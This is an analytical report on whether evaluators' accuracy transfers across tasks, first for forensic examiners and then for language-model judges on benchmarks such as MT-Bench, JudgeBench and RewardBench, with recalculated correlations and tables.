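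Even that spread may reflect little real difference in skill. With only 20 matching and 20 non-matching pairs, luck could give equally skilled examiners d′ scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 at these levels of accuracy. If scores in the examiners' own field had a reliability of 0.3 and scores in other fields had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.45 would shrink to only 0.17 in the measured scores. A study of 85 people would then have about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant correlation.

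Pooling the three disciplines probably lowered the correlation further. Novices scored only slightly above chance on fingerprints and varied little, so any competent examiner's lead there looked very large in novice standard deviations. In their own discipline, fingerprint examiners averaged about 4.1 novice standard deviations above novices, compared with 0.8 for face examiners and 1.1 for firearms examiners. The order changed outside their own disciplines. Fingerprint examiners averaged only about 0.7, because that score did not include fingerprints, while face examiners averaged about 2.0 and firearms examiners about 0.9.

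These differences between disciplines would produce a correlation of roughly −0.3 even if home and outside scores were unrelated within each discipline. The observed correlation is higher, at −0.09, so the better fingerprint examiners, for example, may also have tended to be better with faces and cartridge cases. Separate correlations for each discipline would be a fairer test, although 13 face examiners are too few for a useful estimate.

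Searston and Tangen's experiments avoid the pooling problem because all their experts were fingerprint examiners. Among these experts, accuracy with prints and accuracy with upside-down faces correlated at 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second. With 16 people in each experiment, the two results are compatible with the same true correlation. Their average is about 0.3, but the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

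The null result is therefore weak evidence that examiners' skill in their own field is unrelated to their skill in other fields. It is better evidence of the limits of a short test, since a laboratory that had given its examiners these 40 comparisons in their own field would have learned almost nothing about which of them to trust with unfamiliar material.

### When a group's advantage transfers but its ranking does not

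Examiners as a group can do well outside their field even though their individual scores within it predict little about their scores elsewhere. These results are compatible because a correlation among examiners compares each person with the examiners' own average. If training or recruitment raises every examiner's accuracy on unfamiliar material by ten percentage points, examiners will beat novices on that material, but their ranking relative to one another will stay the same.

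Pooling the two groups would hide the difference, as it would with any mixture of weak and strong evaluators. Given the averages and spreads that Growns and colleagues report, scores on fingerprints and cartridge cases would correlate at about 0.42 in a study with equal numbers of fingerprint examiners and novices, even if the scores were unrelated within each group.

Someone choosing an evaluator can therefore learn more from whether a candidate belongs to an expert group than from the candidate's score within it. If scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen examiner from another field would outscore a randomly chosen novice about 88% of the time with fingerprints, 78% with cartridge cases and 62% with faces. When no specialist is available, it makes sense to prefer an examiner from a neighbouring discipline to a layperson. Growns and colleagues still advise against letting examiners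 practise outside their discipline, because specialists were more accurate and mistakes can contribute to wrongful convictions.

Groups with similar discrimination can also differ in severity. Towler and colleagues found that 16 forensic examiners and 37 super-recognisers performed about equally well on an international proficiency test with 20 difficult pairs of faces. The examiners averaged 91%, the super-recognisers 88% and novices 76%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. But the super-recognisers leaned towards answering "same person", and were sometimes very confident when that answer was wrong. The examiners did not lean that way and were more willing to call a comparison inconclusive. A police force looking for possible suspects might accept the extra false matches, but a court would have good reason to prefer the examiners.

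## How model judges rank across benchmarks

A benchmark is a published test that many research groups use, and those discussed here are all known-answer sets. A language model can judge thousands of cases from several benchmarks within days, which no fingerprint examiner or essay marker could do, so researchers can compare the same judges on different tasks with fairly little sampling error. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues had 21 model judges from nine providers make about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks. They concluded that rankings do not transfer from one benchmark to another, but their figures support a weaker conclusion.

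### What the three benchmarks ask of a judge

In MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, the judge sees a request and two responses and picks the better response. The benchmarks differ in the source of the verdicts used to grade the judge's choices.

In MT-Bench, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, experts compared two chatbots' answers to open-ended questions and voted for the one they preferred or for a tie. Experts often disagree about such questions, so even an ideal judge could not match every vote. Norman and colleagues used 2,391 of these comparisons.

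JudgeBench, which Sijun Tan and colleagues published in 2024, labels responses by objective correctness. Its main set has 350 pairs of responses to problems in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and only one response in each pair is correct. GPT-4o generated both responses, so they tend to look alike and a judge usually has to work out which one is right.

RewardBench, by Nathan Lambert and colleagues, mixes the two kinds of label. Its nearly 3,000 pairs cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and each has a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Some labels reflect preference, but many rejected responses contain a flaw that can be checked, such as a bug in a program. The standard loading program puts the chosen response first in every pair, so Norman and colleagues randomised the order. Otherwise every judge would get a kappa of 0, because all agreement counts as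 chance when the correct verdict never varies.

### Large shifts in rank

When Norman and colleagues ranked the judges by kappa, 11 of the 21 moved by four or more places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th.

The paper contradicts itself on two details. The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the results section and the table of ranks give 15. The text also places both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in the top three on every benchmark, but the table ranks Claude Opus 4.6 fourth on RewardBench, with a kappa of 0.879 against 0.880 for third place. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on every benchmark. Leaving out Claude Sonnet 4 would make both statements true, so they probably come from an earlier version with 20 judges.

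Rank shifts are a poor measure of transfer because they ignore how far apart the judges' kappas are. A correlation between the judges' kappas on two benchmarks takes those distances into account. Norman and colleagues did not report any such correlations, so the ones below were calculated from their table of results. The second column uses ranks instead of kappas. The ten newest judges are those released from October 2025 onwards.

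| Benchmarks compared | All 21 judges | All 21, by rank | Ten newest | Ten newest without GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench and JudgeBench | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| MT-Bench and RewardBench | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| JudgeBench and RewardBench | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

These correlations are well above zero, which suggests that judging ability has a substantial general component, particularly between JudgeBench and RewardBench. If the scores are roughly normal, the better of two judges on RewardBench has about an 82% chance of also being better on JudgeBench, compared with about 73% for the better of two judges on MT-Bench. Both relationships are much stronger than the correlation of 0.19 between tests of judging people.

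The estimates are rough. With 21 judges, the true correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.85, and models from the same company are not fully independent. The result for the ten newest judges depends heavily on GPT-5.4-mini, which ranked last of the ten on all three benchmarks. Without it, the correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench falls from 0.76 to 0.51, and nine judges are too few to distinguish 0.51 from zero.

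### How a general component coexists with large rank shifts

Judges' scores are closer together on MT-Bench, where kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511, than on JudgeBench, where it ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. The judges ranked 5th to 17th on MT-Bench all lie within 0.035 of one another, so a change of that size could move a judge twelve places. On JudgeBench, the same change would usually move a judge only one or two places. Sampling error alone gives each MT-Bench kappa a standard error of about 0.015, roughly twice the average gap between neighbouring judges. Some of the differences in rank between the benchmarks would therefore occur even if the judges' true order were the same on both.

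The correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench comes entirely from the four best and four worst judges on MT-Bench. Among the thirteen in between, it is −0.40, which is compatible with no relationship in such a small group. MT-Bench can separate very good judges from poor ones, but using it to choose among the middle thirteen would work about as well as picking at random. The correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench is more robust. Removing the three judges that did worst on RewardBench raises it slightly, to 0.89.

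Bunching explains only part of Llama 3.3 70B's fall. If its kappa on MT-Bench had been 0.034 lower, it would have ranked 16th there and dropped only four places. But its kappa on JudgeBench would still have been 0.283, well below the roughly 0.63 expected from its MT-Bench result and the trend across all the judges. That gap is too large to be sampling error, so it is good evidence of an evaluator-by-task effect.

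The same weakness shows up in other older models. All four judges released in 2024 finished in the bottom five on JudgeBench, yet two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, were in the top eight on MT-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have nearly equal kappas on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), but on JudgeBench their kappas are 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606. The best of the older models seem to predict people's preferences about as well as newer ones, but they are much worse at identifying the correct answer.

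The judges' accuracy transferred less well than their ranking. Llama 3.3 70B matched 84% of the labels on MT-Bench (excluding ties), 66% on JudgeBench and 89% on RewardBench. Testing it only on MT-Bench would have underestimated its error rate on JudgeBench by about half.

All of these results come from one prompt template, and Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of the models that had it. Judges that reason at length before answering might rank differently.

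### Repeating a verdict and favouring a position

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges several times on the same pairs, with the two responses in both orders. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly preferred one position. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988, and its choices between the two positions were 12.5 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family, was only 0.2 points away, so a company's larger model can be a poor guide to the position bias of its smaller one.

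A judge's flip rate is the share of pairs on which its verdict changes when the two responses swap places. Flip rates tend to rise on harder material. The average rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 8% to 25%, so a low flip rate on easy comparisons does not guarantee a low one on difficult comparisons. But the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fell from about 4% to 2%.

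Test-retest reliability and flip rate both partly carry over from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, with cross-benchmark correlations of 0.65 and 0.66, calculated from the published figures for these 17 judges. Flip rate on MT-Bench is the better predictor of kappa on JudgeBench, correlating with it at −0.54, while test-retest reliability on MT-Bench has almost no relationship with it (−0.09). With 17 judges the −0.54 figure is imprecise, but it suggests that someone with time for only one extra check should swap the responses instead of running the same test again.

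Repeated runs do little to improve accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, voted several times on each pair in LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether judges can tell which response follows the instructions. One vote was right 46.3% of the time and the majority of five 48.2%, because the model kept making the same mistakes. Across eight judges, accuracy on LLMBar had a correlation of −0.96 with the flip rate, which is how often a judge changes its verdict when the two responses swap places. This is partly because both figures come from the same benchmark, and a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders.

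A stricter score counts a verdict only if the judge is right in both orders of the two answers. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this score to seven judges on six benchmarks. Rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks averaged 0.87, and none was below 0.71. The three rank correlations from the 21-judge study average 0.63. The higher average here is probably due in part to the large differences among the seven judges, whose scores on JudgeBench ran from 36% to 87%.

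In the same study, the ranking of the seven judges transferred between two benchmarks, but their scores did not. JudgeBench-Pro, a version of JudgeBench with features added to mislead judges, lowered their scores by an average of 31 points, with Claude Haiku 4.5 falling from 66% to 16%. The order of the judges was the same on both versions. An organisation could have used JudgeBench to choose the best of these judges for the harder material, but its estimate of how often that judge would be right could have been badly wrong.

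Judges' ranking on a specific ability sometimes differed from their overall ranking. On 139 difficult pairs, each built to contain one kind of error, the two judges best at noticing a missing qualification were the weakest and third-weakest of the seven overall. Only 30 of the pairs tested this ability, so the exact order is unreliable, but the result is still a reason to test separately for any type of error that would be especially harmful.

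### Newer judges

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) provides a useful check on the 21-judge study because the two share no judges. Fourteen of Subramanian's judges are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Three more are ordinary language models used without reasoning: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and the small Qwen3.5-4B. The comparison includes MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench in which the judge picks the best of four responses.

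Correlations calculated from the published accuracies are close to those for the earlier judges, despite the new models, the new version of RewardBench and the use of accuracy instead of kappa.

| Benchmarks compared | 21 judges from Norman and colleagues | 17 judges from Subramanian |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench and JudgeBench | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| MT-Bench and RewardBench or RewardBench 2 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
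| JudgeBench and RewardBench or RewardBench 2 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

MT-Bench scores were also close together here, between 80.2% and 86.3%. GPT-5.6 came second on JudgeBench but joint 11th on MT-Bench, where it was only 3.2 points behind the leader. With 313 comparisons, each MT-Bench accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so we can infer very little about GPT-5.6 from its drop of nine places.

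Subramanian also found that scores on tests without judging tasks predict how well decision models judge. Twelve of the models had a score on a public leaderboard that combines 53 such datasets. That score correlated at 0.96 with their average accuracy on JudgeBench, LLMBar and RewardBench 2. The correlation was 0.89 without the Kev models, a family of small models whose leaderboard scores came from later versions. This is strong evidence of a general component among models that differ greatly in capability. The correlation would probably be lower among models of similar strength, as it was for the nine newest judges in the earlier study.

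General ability seems to be a weaker predictor of how well a model judges safety, meaning whether a response is harmful or acceptable. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.62 and 0.68 between models' knowledge scores and their performance as judges on two safety datasets, with many exceptions. Instruction-following ability did not correlate significantly with judging performance on any of the study's three datasets. Performance on one safety task did not always correlate with performance on another.

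Among the strongest recent models, the leader still depends on the benchmark. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared seventeen judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on RewardBench, as it had in Norman and colleagues' study. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on JudgeBench. GPT-5.6 Sol led on HaluEval, which tests whether judges can tell if an answer fits the supplied evidence. Across 4,850 judgements pooled from the three benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol was only 1.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra, and it cost half as much.

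### Beyond choosing the better of two responses

Most of the correlations so far come from benchmarks with nearly the same format, which probably makes transfer look better than it would be across the full range of judging work. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared 11 language models with human annotators on a wider range of 20 language-processing tasks. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, is unrelated to JudgeBench. They found large differences between models, between the properties judged and between types of data, and recommended checking a judge against human annotations for each new use. Agreement measured on one task was a poor forecast of agreement on another, though this alone does not show that the models' ranking changed between tasks. The models tested are also now old.

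Rankings can change greatly when the judge receives the correct answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gave 54 models a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked them to score how well the response matched the reference. Mixtral 8x22B agreed most closely with the human annotators, with a kappa of 0.813, compared with an average of 0.801 among the annotators themselves. But in the 21-judge study, it ranked 20th on MT-Bench, 21st on JudgeBench and 19th on RewardBench.

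For the eight models that appear in both studies, the kappas from Han and colleagues correlate at only 0.09 with those on MT-Bench, −0.06 with those on JudgeBench and 0.15 with those on RewardBench. Eight models are too few to rule out a true correlation as high as 0.6. Mixtral 8x22B also wrote some of the responses in the dataset, which may have helped it. Even so, a ranking from pairwise comparison may be a poor guide to choosing a judge that will mark answers against a key. A judge with a key mainly has to compare two texts, so it may mark an answer well even if it could not have solved the problem itself.

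Yang and colleagues audited judges on four datasets in July 2026. Their results show that even the benefit of a larger model depends on the task. LLMBar includes many pairs in which the worse response has been made to look better. PandaLM and Chatbot Arena record human preferences, and the fourth dataset contains 200 technical-support answers from Judge's Verdict. The last two columns compare the smallest and largest of four Qwen3 models.

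| Dataset | Most accurate judge | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | GLM-5.1 (90.0%) | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM | MiniMax-M2.7 (85.7%) | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | mimo-v2-pro (74.2%) | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict | GLM-5.1 (68.0%) | 59.5% | 53.0% |

No judge led on all four datasets. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest raised accuracy by more than 21 points on LLMBar and 6 on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy fell slightly on the other two datasets, but within the margin of error. At least for PandaLM, the results rule out an improvement anywhere near as large as the one on LLMBar. A buyer who had tested both models only on LLMBar would have paid for the larger one and gained almost nothing on work like PandaLM's.

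## Why a model judge's accuracy changes with subject, format and reasoning

A new benchmark can change the subject, the format and the amount of reasoning all at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a shift in the judges' ranking. Experiments that vary one of these at a time help separate their effects. Measured accuracy may also fall even when the judge is no worse, because the established answers used to score it can be less reliable in one domain than in another.

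### Errors in the labels

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on a share a of two-way choices, and a share e of the labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A judge that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time if 5% of the labels are wrong, and 74% of the time if 20% are. If the judge and the labellers make the same mistakes, its measured accuracy will be higher than these figures.

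*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports accuracy separately for "nearly agree" and "ambiguous" cases. With a basic prompt, judges scored 98.1% on the "nearly agree" cases and 61.8% on the ambiguous ones. These two groups made up less than a third of the judgements but contained all 406 errors. At the same low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 63.1% on the ambiguous cases and the older, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 63.8%. A better model would normally score higher on cases that were merely difficult, so the labels probably limit these scores.

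### Judging an answer the judge could not have written

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how far judging depends on knowing the subject. Financial professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Six language models answered these questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and experts marked the answers.

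Five of the models then acted as judges. Each had already answered the questions, so the researchers could compare its agreement with the experts on questions it got right and those it got wrong. They tested each judge with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with an expert's. The table gives the average kappa for the five judges, calculated from the published results.

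| Task | Judge's own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the correct response of two | Right | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Choose the correct response of two | Wrong | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Mark one response right or wrong | Right | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Mark one response right or wrong | Wrong | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges were little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. Giving them the expert's reference removed most of the gap between these questions and the ones they had answered correctly, so the main problem seems to have been that the judges didn't know the answer. The questions they got wrong were presumably also harder, which could have made the responses harder to judge for other reasons. The experts marked with the same references, which may have raised their agreement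 with the judges somewhat, since a judge and an expert who follow the same key will share any mistake in it.

Some judging prompts ask the model to write its own answer first. This improved its judgments when its answer was right and tended to worsen them when it was wrong, at least when it was choosing between two responses. GPT-4o's kappa on pairs rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had answered incorrectly.

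A reference answer written by a model can help a judge, provided it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges given its answers as references had an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 with the experts' references and 0.46 with no reference. With references that people had deliberately made wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. Faulty references do occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

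A small model with a good reference can outperform a larger model without one. On pairs from questions it could not answer, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with the expert's reference, while GPT-4o reached 0.30 without it. This helps explain why Mixtral 8x22B ranked first among 54 judges that graded answers against a key, but near the bottom when it had to choose between responses without one.

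Differences in knowledge alone can change which of two judges is more accurate. Llama 3.3 70B answered 85% of the mathematics and reasoning questions correctly but only 46% of the finance questions, while GPT-4o answered 75% and 68%. Suppose that both models use their knowledge equally well, picking the right response from 90% of pairs when they know the answer and from 60% when they don't. Llama would then be the more accurate judge in mathematics and reasoning, with about 86% to GPT-4o's 83%, but the less accurate one in finance, with about 74% to GPT-4o's 80%.

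Stronger models had an advantage because they could answer more questions, but the gap in judging performance between questions they could and could not answer was no smaller. None of the five judges is recent. Current models can presumably answer many more finance questions, but the study gives no reason to trust their judgments on the questions they still get wrong.

Unreliable labels probably don't explain the gap. All three experts gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of responses, but the researchers used the consensus and dropped the 14% of cases that had none. GPT-4o's kappa against the same labels rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it had the expert's reference, which could not have happened if most of the labels were noise.

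### Reasoning demand

A judge may know a subject well and still fail to find the faulty step in a long argument. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* to test this. They took difficult questions with checkable answers from existing datasets and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and for each they paired a right response with a wrong one. A second model helped remove responses that the automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their formatting.

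Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders. A verdict counted as correct if the judge chose the right response both times, or chose it once and called a tie once. The table shows some of the original results and the number of pairs in each subject.

| Judge | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | All (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
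| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63% | 69% | 84% | 83% | 71% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 81% |

Tan and colleagues described GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. That baseline is right for a judge that picks the same response in both presentation orders for reasons unrelated to correctness. A judge that guessed separately each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of pairs, so GPT-4o had more ability than the comparison with 50% suggests.

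The two o3-mini rows come from the same model with different amounts of reasoning before the verdict. More reasoning raised its accuracy by 20 points on reasoning problems and 17 on coding, but by only 4 or 5 on knowledge and mathematics. The size of the coding gain is uncertain because there were only 42 coding pairs. The pattern is still plausible, because a model can find a bug in a program by thinking for longer but cannot learn a missing fact that way.

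The researchers also had four models solve the problems themselves. Overall, each model's accuracy as a solver was within 7 points of its accuracy as a judge, and within 2 points for three of the four. The two accuracies are not fully comparable, because a judge choosing between two responses gets more right by luck than a solver does. The gap also varied widely by subject. All four models were more accurate as solvers than as judges in coding, by 14 to 38 points, but less accurate in mathematics, by 2 to 27 points. (The published mathematics and reasoning scores for Llama as a solver appear to be swapped, because 63.27% is not a possible score on 56 questions.) Being able to solve a problem is therefore a useful sign that a model can judge it, but a weaker one for code.

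A judge may find it especially hard to spot the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64% on responses written by GPT-4o to 45% on responses it had written itself. Four other judges' scores fell by only 1 to 7 points when Claude's responses replaced GPT-4o's. The known-answer set should therefore include work from the model that the judge will be grading, particularly if the judge will be grading its own work.

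By 2026 the best judges scored far higher than this. Claude Opus 4.6 matched over 95% of the JudgeBench labels in tests by Norman and colleagues, which used a different scoring rule. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists 93.5% for Kimi-K3 and 90.9% for the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B, but only 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 59.7% for Llama-4-Scout. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 154 but not out of 350, so they probably cover only the knowledge questions. No judge in the original study exceeded 68% on those questions.

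If a judge can match 95% of JudgeBench's labels, few of them can be wrong. But on Arena-Expert, a set of human preferences, Kimi-K3 scored 59.0% and Llama-4-Scout 59.5%, though they were 34 points apart on JudgeBench. Better reasoning evidently does little to help a judge predict which of two answers a particular person will prefer, and disagreement among people probably keeps every judge's score low.

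### One response or two

The judges in Krumdick and colleagues' study agreed with the experts more closely when choosing between two responses than when grading a single response. Their average kappa was 0.64 for pairs and 0.42 for single responses when the judges had no reference and could answer the question themselves. The researchers warn against treating this as proof that comparing pairs is the better method. Every pair contained one right and one wrong response, usually from models of different ability, so many choices were easy.

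Signal detection theory predicts that an evaluator will be more accurate on pairs than on single responses, even when the material is the same. A neutral evaluator with a d′ of 2 marks 84% of single responses correctly. When it compares a good response with a bad one, it picks the better one with a probability of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given value. With a d′ of 2, that is 92%. Severity doesn't affect the comparison, because the evaluator doesn't have to decide how good a response must be to pass. A judge that scored 92% on pairs could therefore drop to 84% or lower on single responses, even if it discriminates between good and bad responses equally well in both formats.

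### Answers based on supplied documents

Many AI systems answer questions from documents supplied with the question. A judge of such an answer doesn't need to know the subject, but it has to check each statement against the documents. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested judges on this task with 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries. They told the judges to compare each pair first on whether the answers refused only when the document lacked the information, then on faithfulness to the document, then on completeness, and finally on conciseness.

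The best judge, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly in both orders on 55.3% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. The results for three general models vary greatly by criterion.

| What the judge should prefer | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer over a needless refusal | 28% | 60% | 96% |
| A justified refusal over an invented answer | 43% | 48% | 48% |
| The more faithful answer | 35% | 58% | 84% |
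| The more faithful summary | 35% | 48% | 59% |
| The more complete answer | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| The more complete summary | 41% | 52% | 64% |
| The more concise answer | 11% | 16% | 15% |
| The more concise summary | 21% | 28% | 27% |

Stronger models were much better at recognising faithful answers, but hardly better at accepting a justified refusal or preferring a concise response. All three models scored well below 25% on conciseness, so they must have consistently chosen the longer response in many pairs. Xu and colleagues link this to model judges' known preference for longer responses. Giving the judges only the relevant criterion, instead of the full order of priorities, helped somewhat with conciseness and refusals but made little difference overall.

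The judges also sometimes reached correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. The researchers had GPT-4o check the explanations of six judges. When they counted only correct verdicts that rested on the right criterion, accuracy fell by about 20 points on average. GPT-4o may have misread some explanations, but a judge that reaches the right verdict for an irrelevant reason is less likely to be right again on new material.

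Labels are more reliable for some of these criteria than for others. When an unsupported claim was deliberately added to an answer by a model, there is little doubt about which version is less faithful. It is easier to dispute whether two summaries are equally complete, and so whether the shorter one should win. Wrong labels could explain some of the errors on conciseness, but random label errors would pull scores towards 50%, not down to 11%. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to how well current judges would do.

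### Agents that use tools

To complete a task, an AI agent may have to call several programs, or tools, with the right inputs and in the right order. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested six general models as judges of such work. They created 3,808 tasks, each with a correct sequence of tool calls, and wrote easy, medium and hard versions of each request. Five models attempted the tasks. A program scored every attempt against the correct sequence on four measures, including the choice and order of tools, and the judges gave each attempt 0, 0.5 or 1 on the same measures.

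The researchers report "alignment", which is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's score and the program's. All six judges became less aligned as the requests got harder, especially when they did not see the correct sequence. For hard requests without that sequence, the researchers give a range of 77% to 82% and call it a ceiling that better judges could not exceed. Their full results vary more, from 69% for attempts by the weakest model to 85% for attempts by Llama 3.3 70B, but the judges' alignment differed by no more than 5 points on each model's attempts.

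Leniency may account for much of this ceiling. When the judges didn't see the correct sequence, the prompt made full marks the default. A judge that gave everything full marks would have an alignment equal to the average quality of the work, so its alignment would be higher on a strong model's attempts than on a weak model's. Changing the default to half marks raised alignment by 4 to 6 points for attempts by the two weakest models, but by no more than 1 point for the others. Verma and colleagues conclude that difficulty sets the ceiling for capable agents, but it is hard to tell from alignment whether a judge finds a task hard or passes nearly everything.

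Giving judges the correct sequence of steps sometimes made them worse, unlike the references in the finance study. On average, it lowered alignment by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4, while QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B improved. The researchers suggest that Gemini and GPT-5.4 anchored on the order they were shown and penalised other orders that would have worked. To test this, they gave judges a sequence from a different task. On hard requests attempted by Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini's alignment was 84.6% without a sequence and 78.9% with either the correct or the wrong one.

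This is weak evidence of anchoring. If Gemini had used the wrong sequence as its standard, it would have rejected almost every attempt, and its alignment would have fallen much further. The program also penalised departures from the correct order, so a judge that penalised them too should have agreed with the program more. A simpler explanation is that seeing any sequence made Gemini stricter than the program. The other results fit this explanation, because the correct sequence improved all six judges' alignment on hard requests attempted by the two weakest models, where there was more bad work to catch.

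Reasoning made almost no difference here. Turning it on or off in QwQ-32B never changed alignment by more than 0.3 points in 24 comparisons, whereas more reasoning had raised o3-mini's accuracy on JudgeBench's reasoning problems by 20 points. Gains from reasoning on one kind of judging task are therefore weak evidence that reasoning will help on another.

The answer key is probably less reliable for the hard requests. The researchers made these requests vaguer but left the correct sequence unchanged, so a sensible reading of a vague request could be marked wrong. One person checked 120 hard cases and agreed with the program on 92.7% of scores overall, but on only 82.5% of scores for tool inputs, where the program penalised harmless extras. The researchers estimate that correcting for those extras would barely change the judges' ranking. However, this correction would not resolve every doubt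 about what a vague request meant.

### Language

Developers often test a judge in English and then use it in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in languages other than English. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or established labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where that comparison was needed. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers reported no such check, and three of those used judges in low-resource languages, for which models have little training text.

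Direct evidence suggests that it is risky to assume a judge that is reliable in one language will be reliable in another. A 2025 study by Fu and Liu found an average kappa of about 0.3 for the consistency of judgements across 25 languages, with the worst results in low-resource languages. Consistency is not accuracy, but when a judge gives different verdicts on equivalent material in two languages, at least one verdict is wrong. Watts and colleagues found that judges agreed less with people when scoring single answers, particularly in Bengali and Odia, and when answers involved cultural detail.

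A model judge's leniency can also change with language. Hada and colleagues tested GPT-4 in nine languages and found that it tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed. This tendency was strongest in low-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet, so a correction for leniency based on English would be too small for those languages.

Fu and Liu found that neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency. However, all the papers in the review appeared by November 2025, and the judges were mostly GPT models from that time or earlier, so the review cannot show how well the strongest models of late 2026 judge these languages.

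Human labels are a more serious problem in multilingual evaluation than in finance or mathematics, because qualified annotators are scarce for many languages and those available may not know the dialect of the text. Some of the fall in agreement could therefore come from the human annotators. Few of the studies provide enough information to estimate how much, so it would help to have several native speakers judge the same cases and to report how often they agree.

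### Models trained as judges

Developers also train models specifically to judge, which can improve their judgment in general or only on material like their training examples. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared trained judges with general models on four benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small differences in content, and PPE, which contains human preferences in several languages. Its JudgeBench scores use 620 pairs, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

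| Judge | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 63.1% | 84.5% | 73.6% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | General, reasoning | 67.1% | 89.9% | 85.2% | 42.9% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | Trained judge | 63.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 41.7% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | Trained judge | 65.8% | 90.5% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
| JudgePanel 14B | Trained judge | 74.5% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 45.6% |

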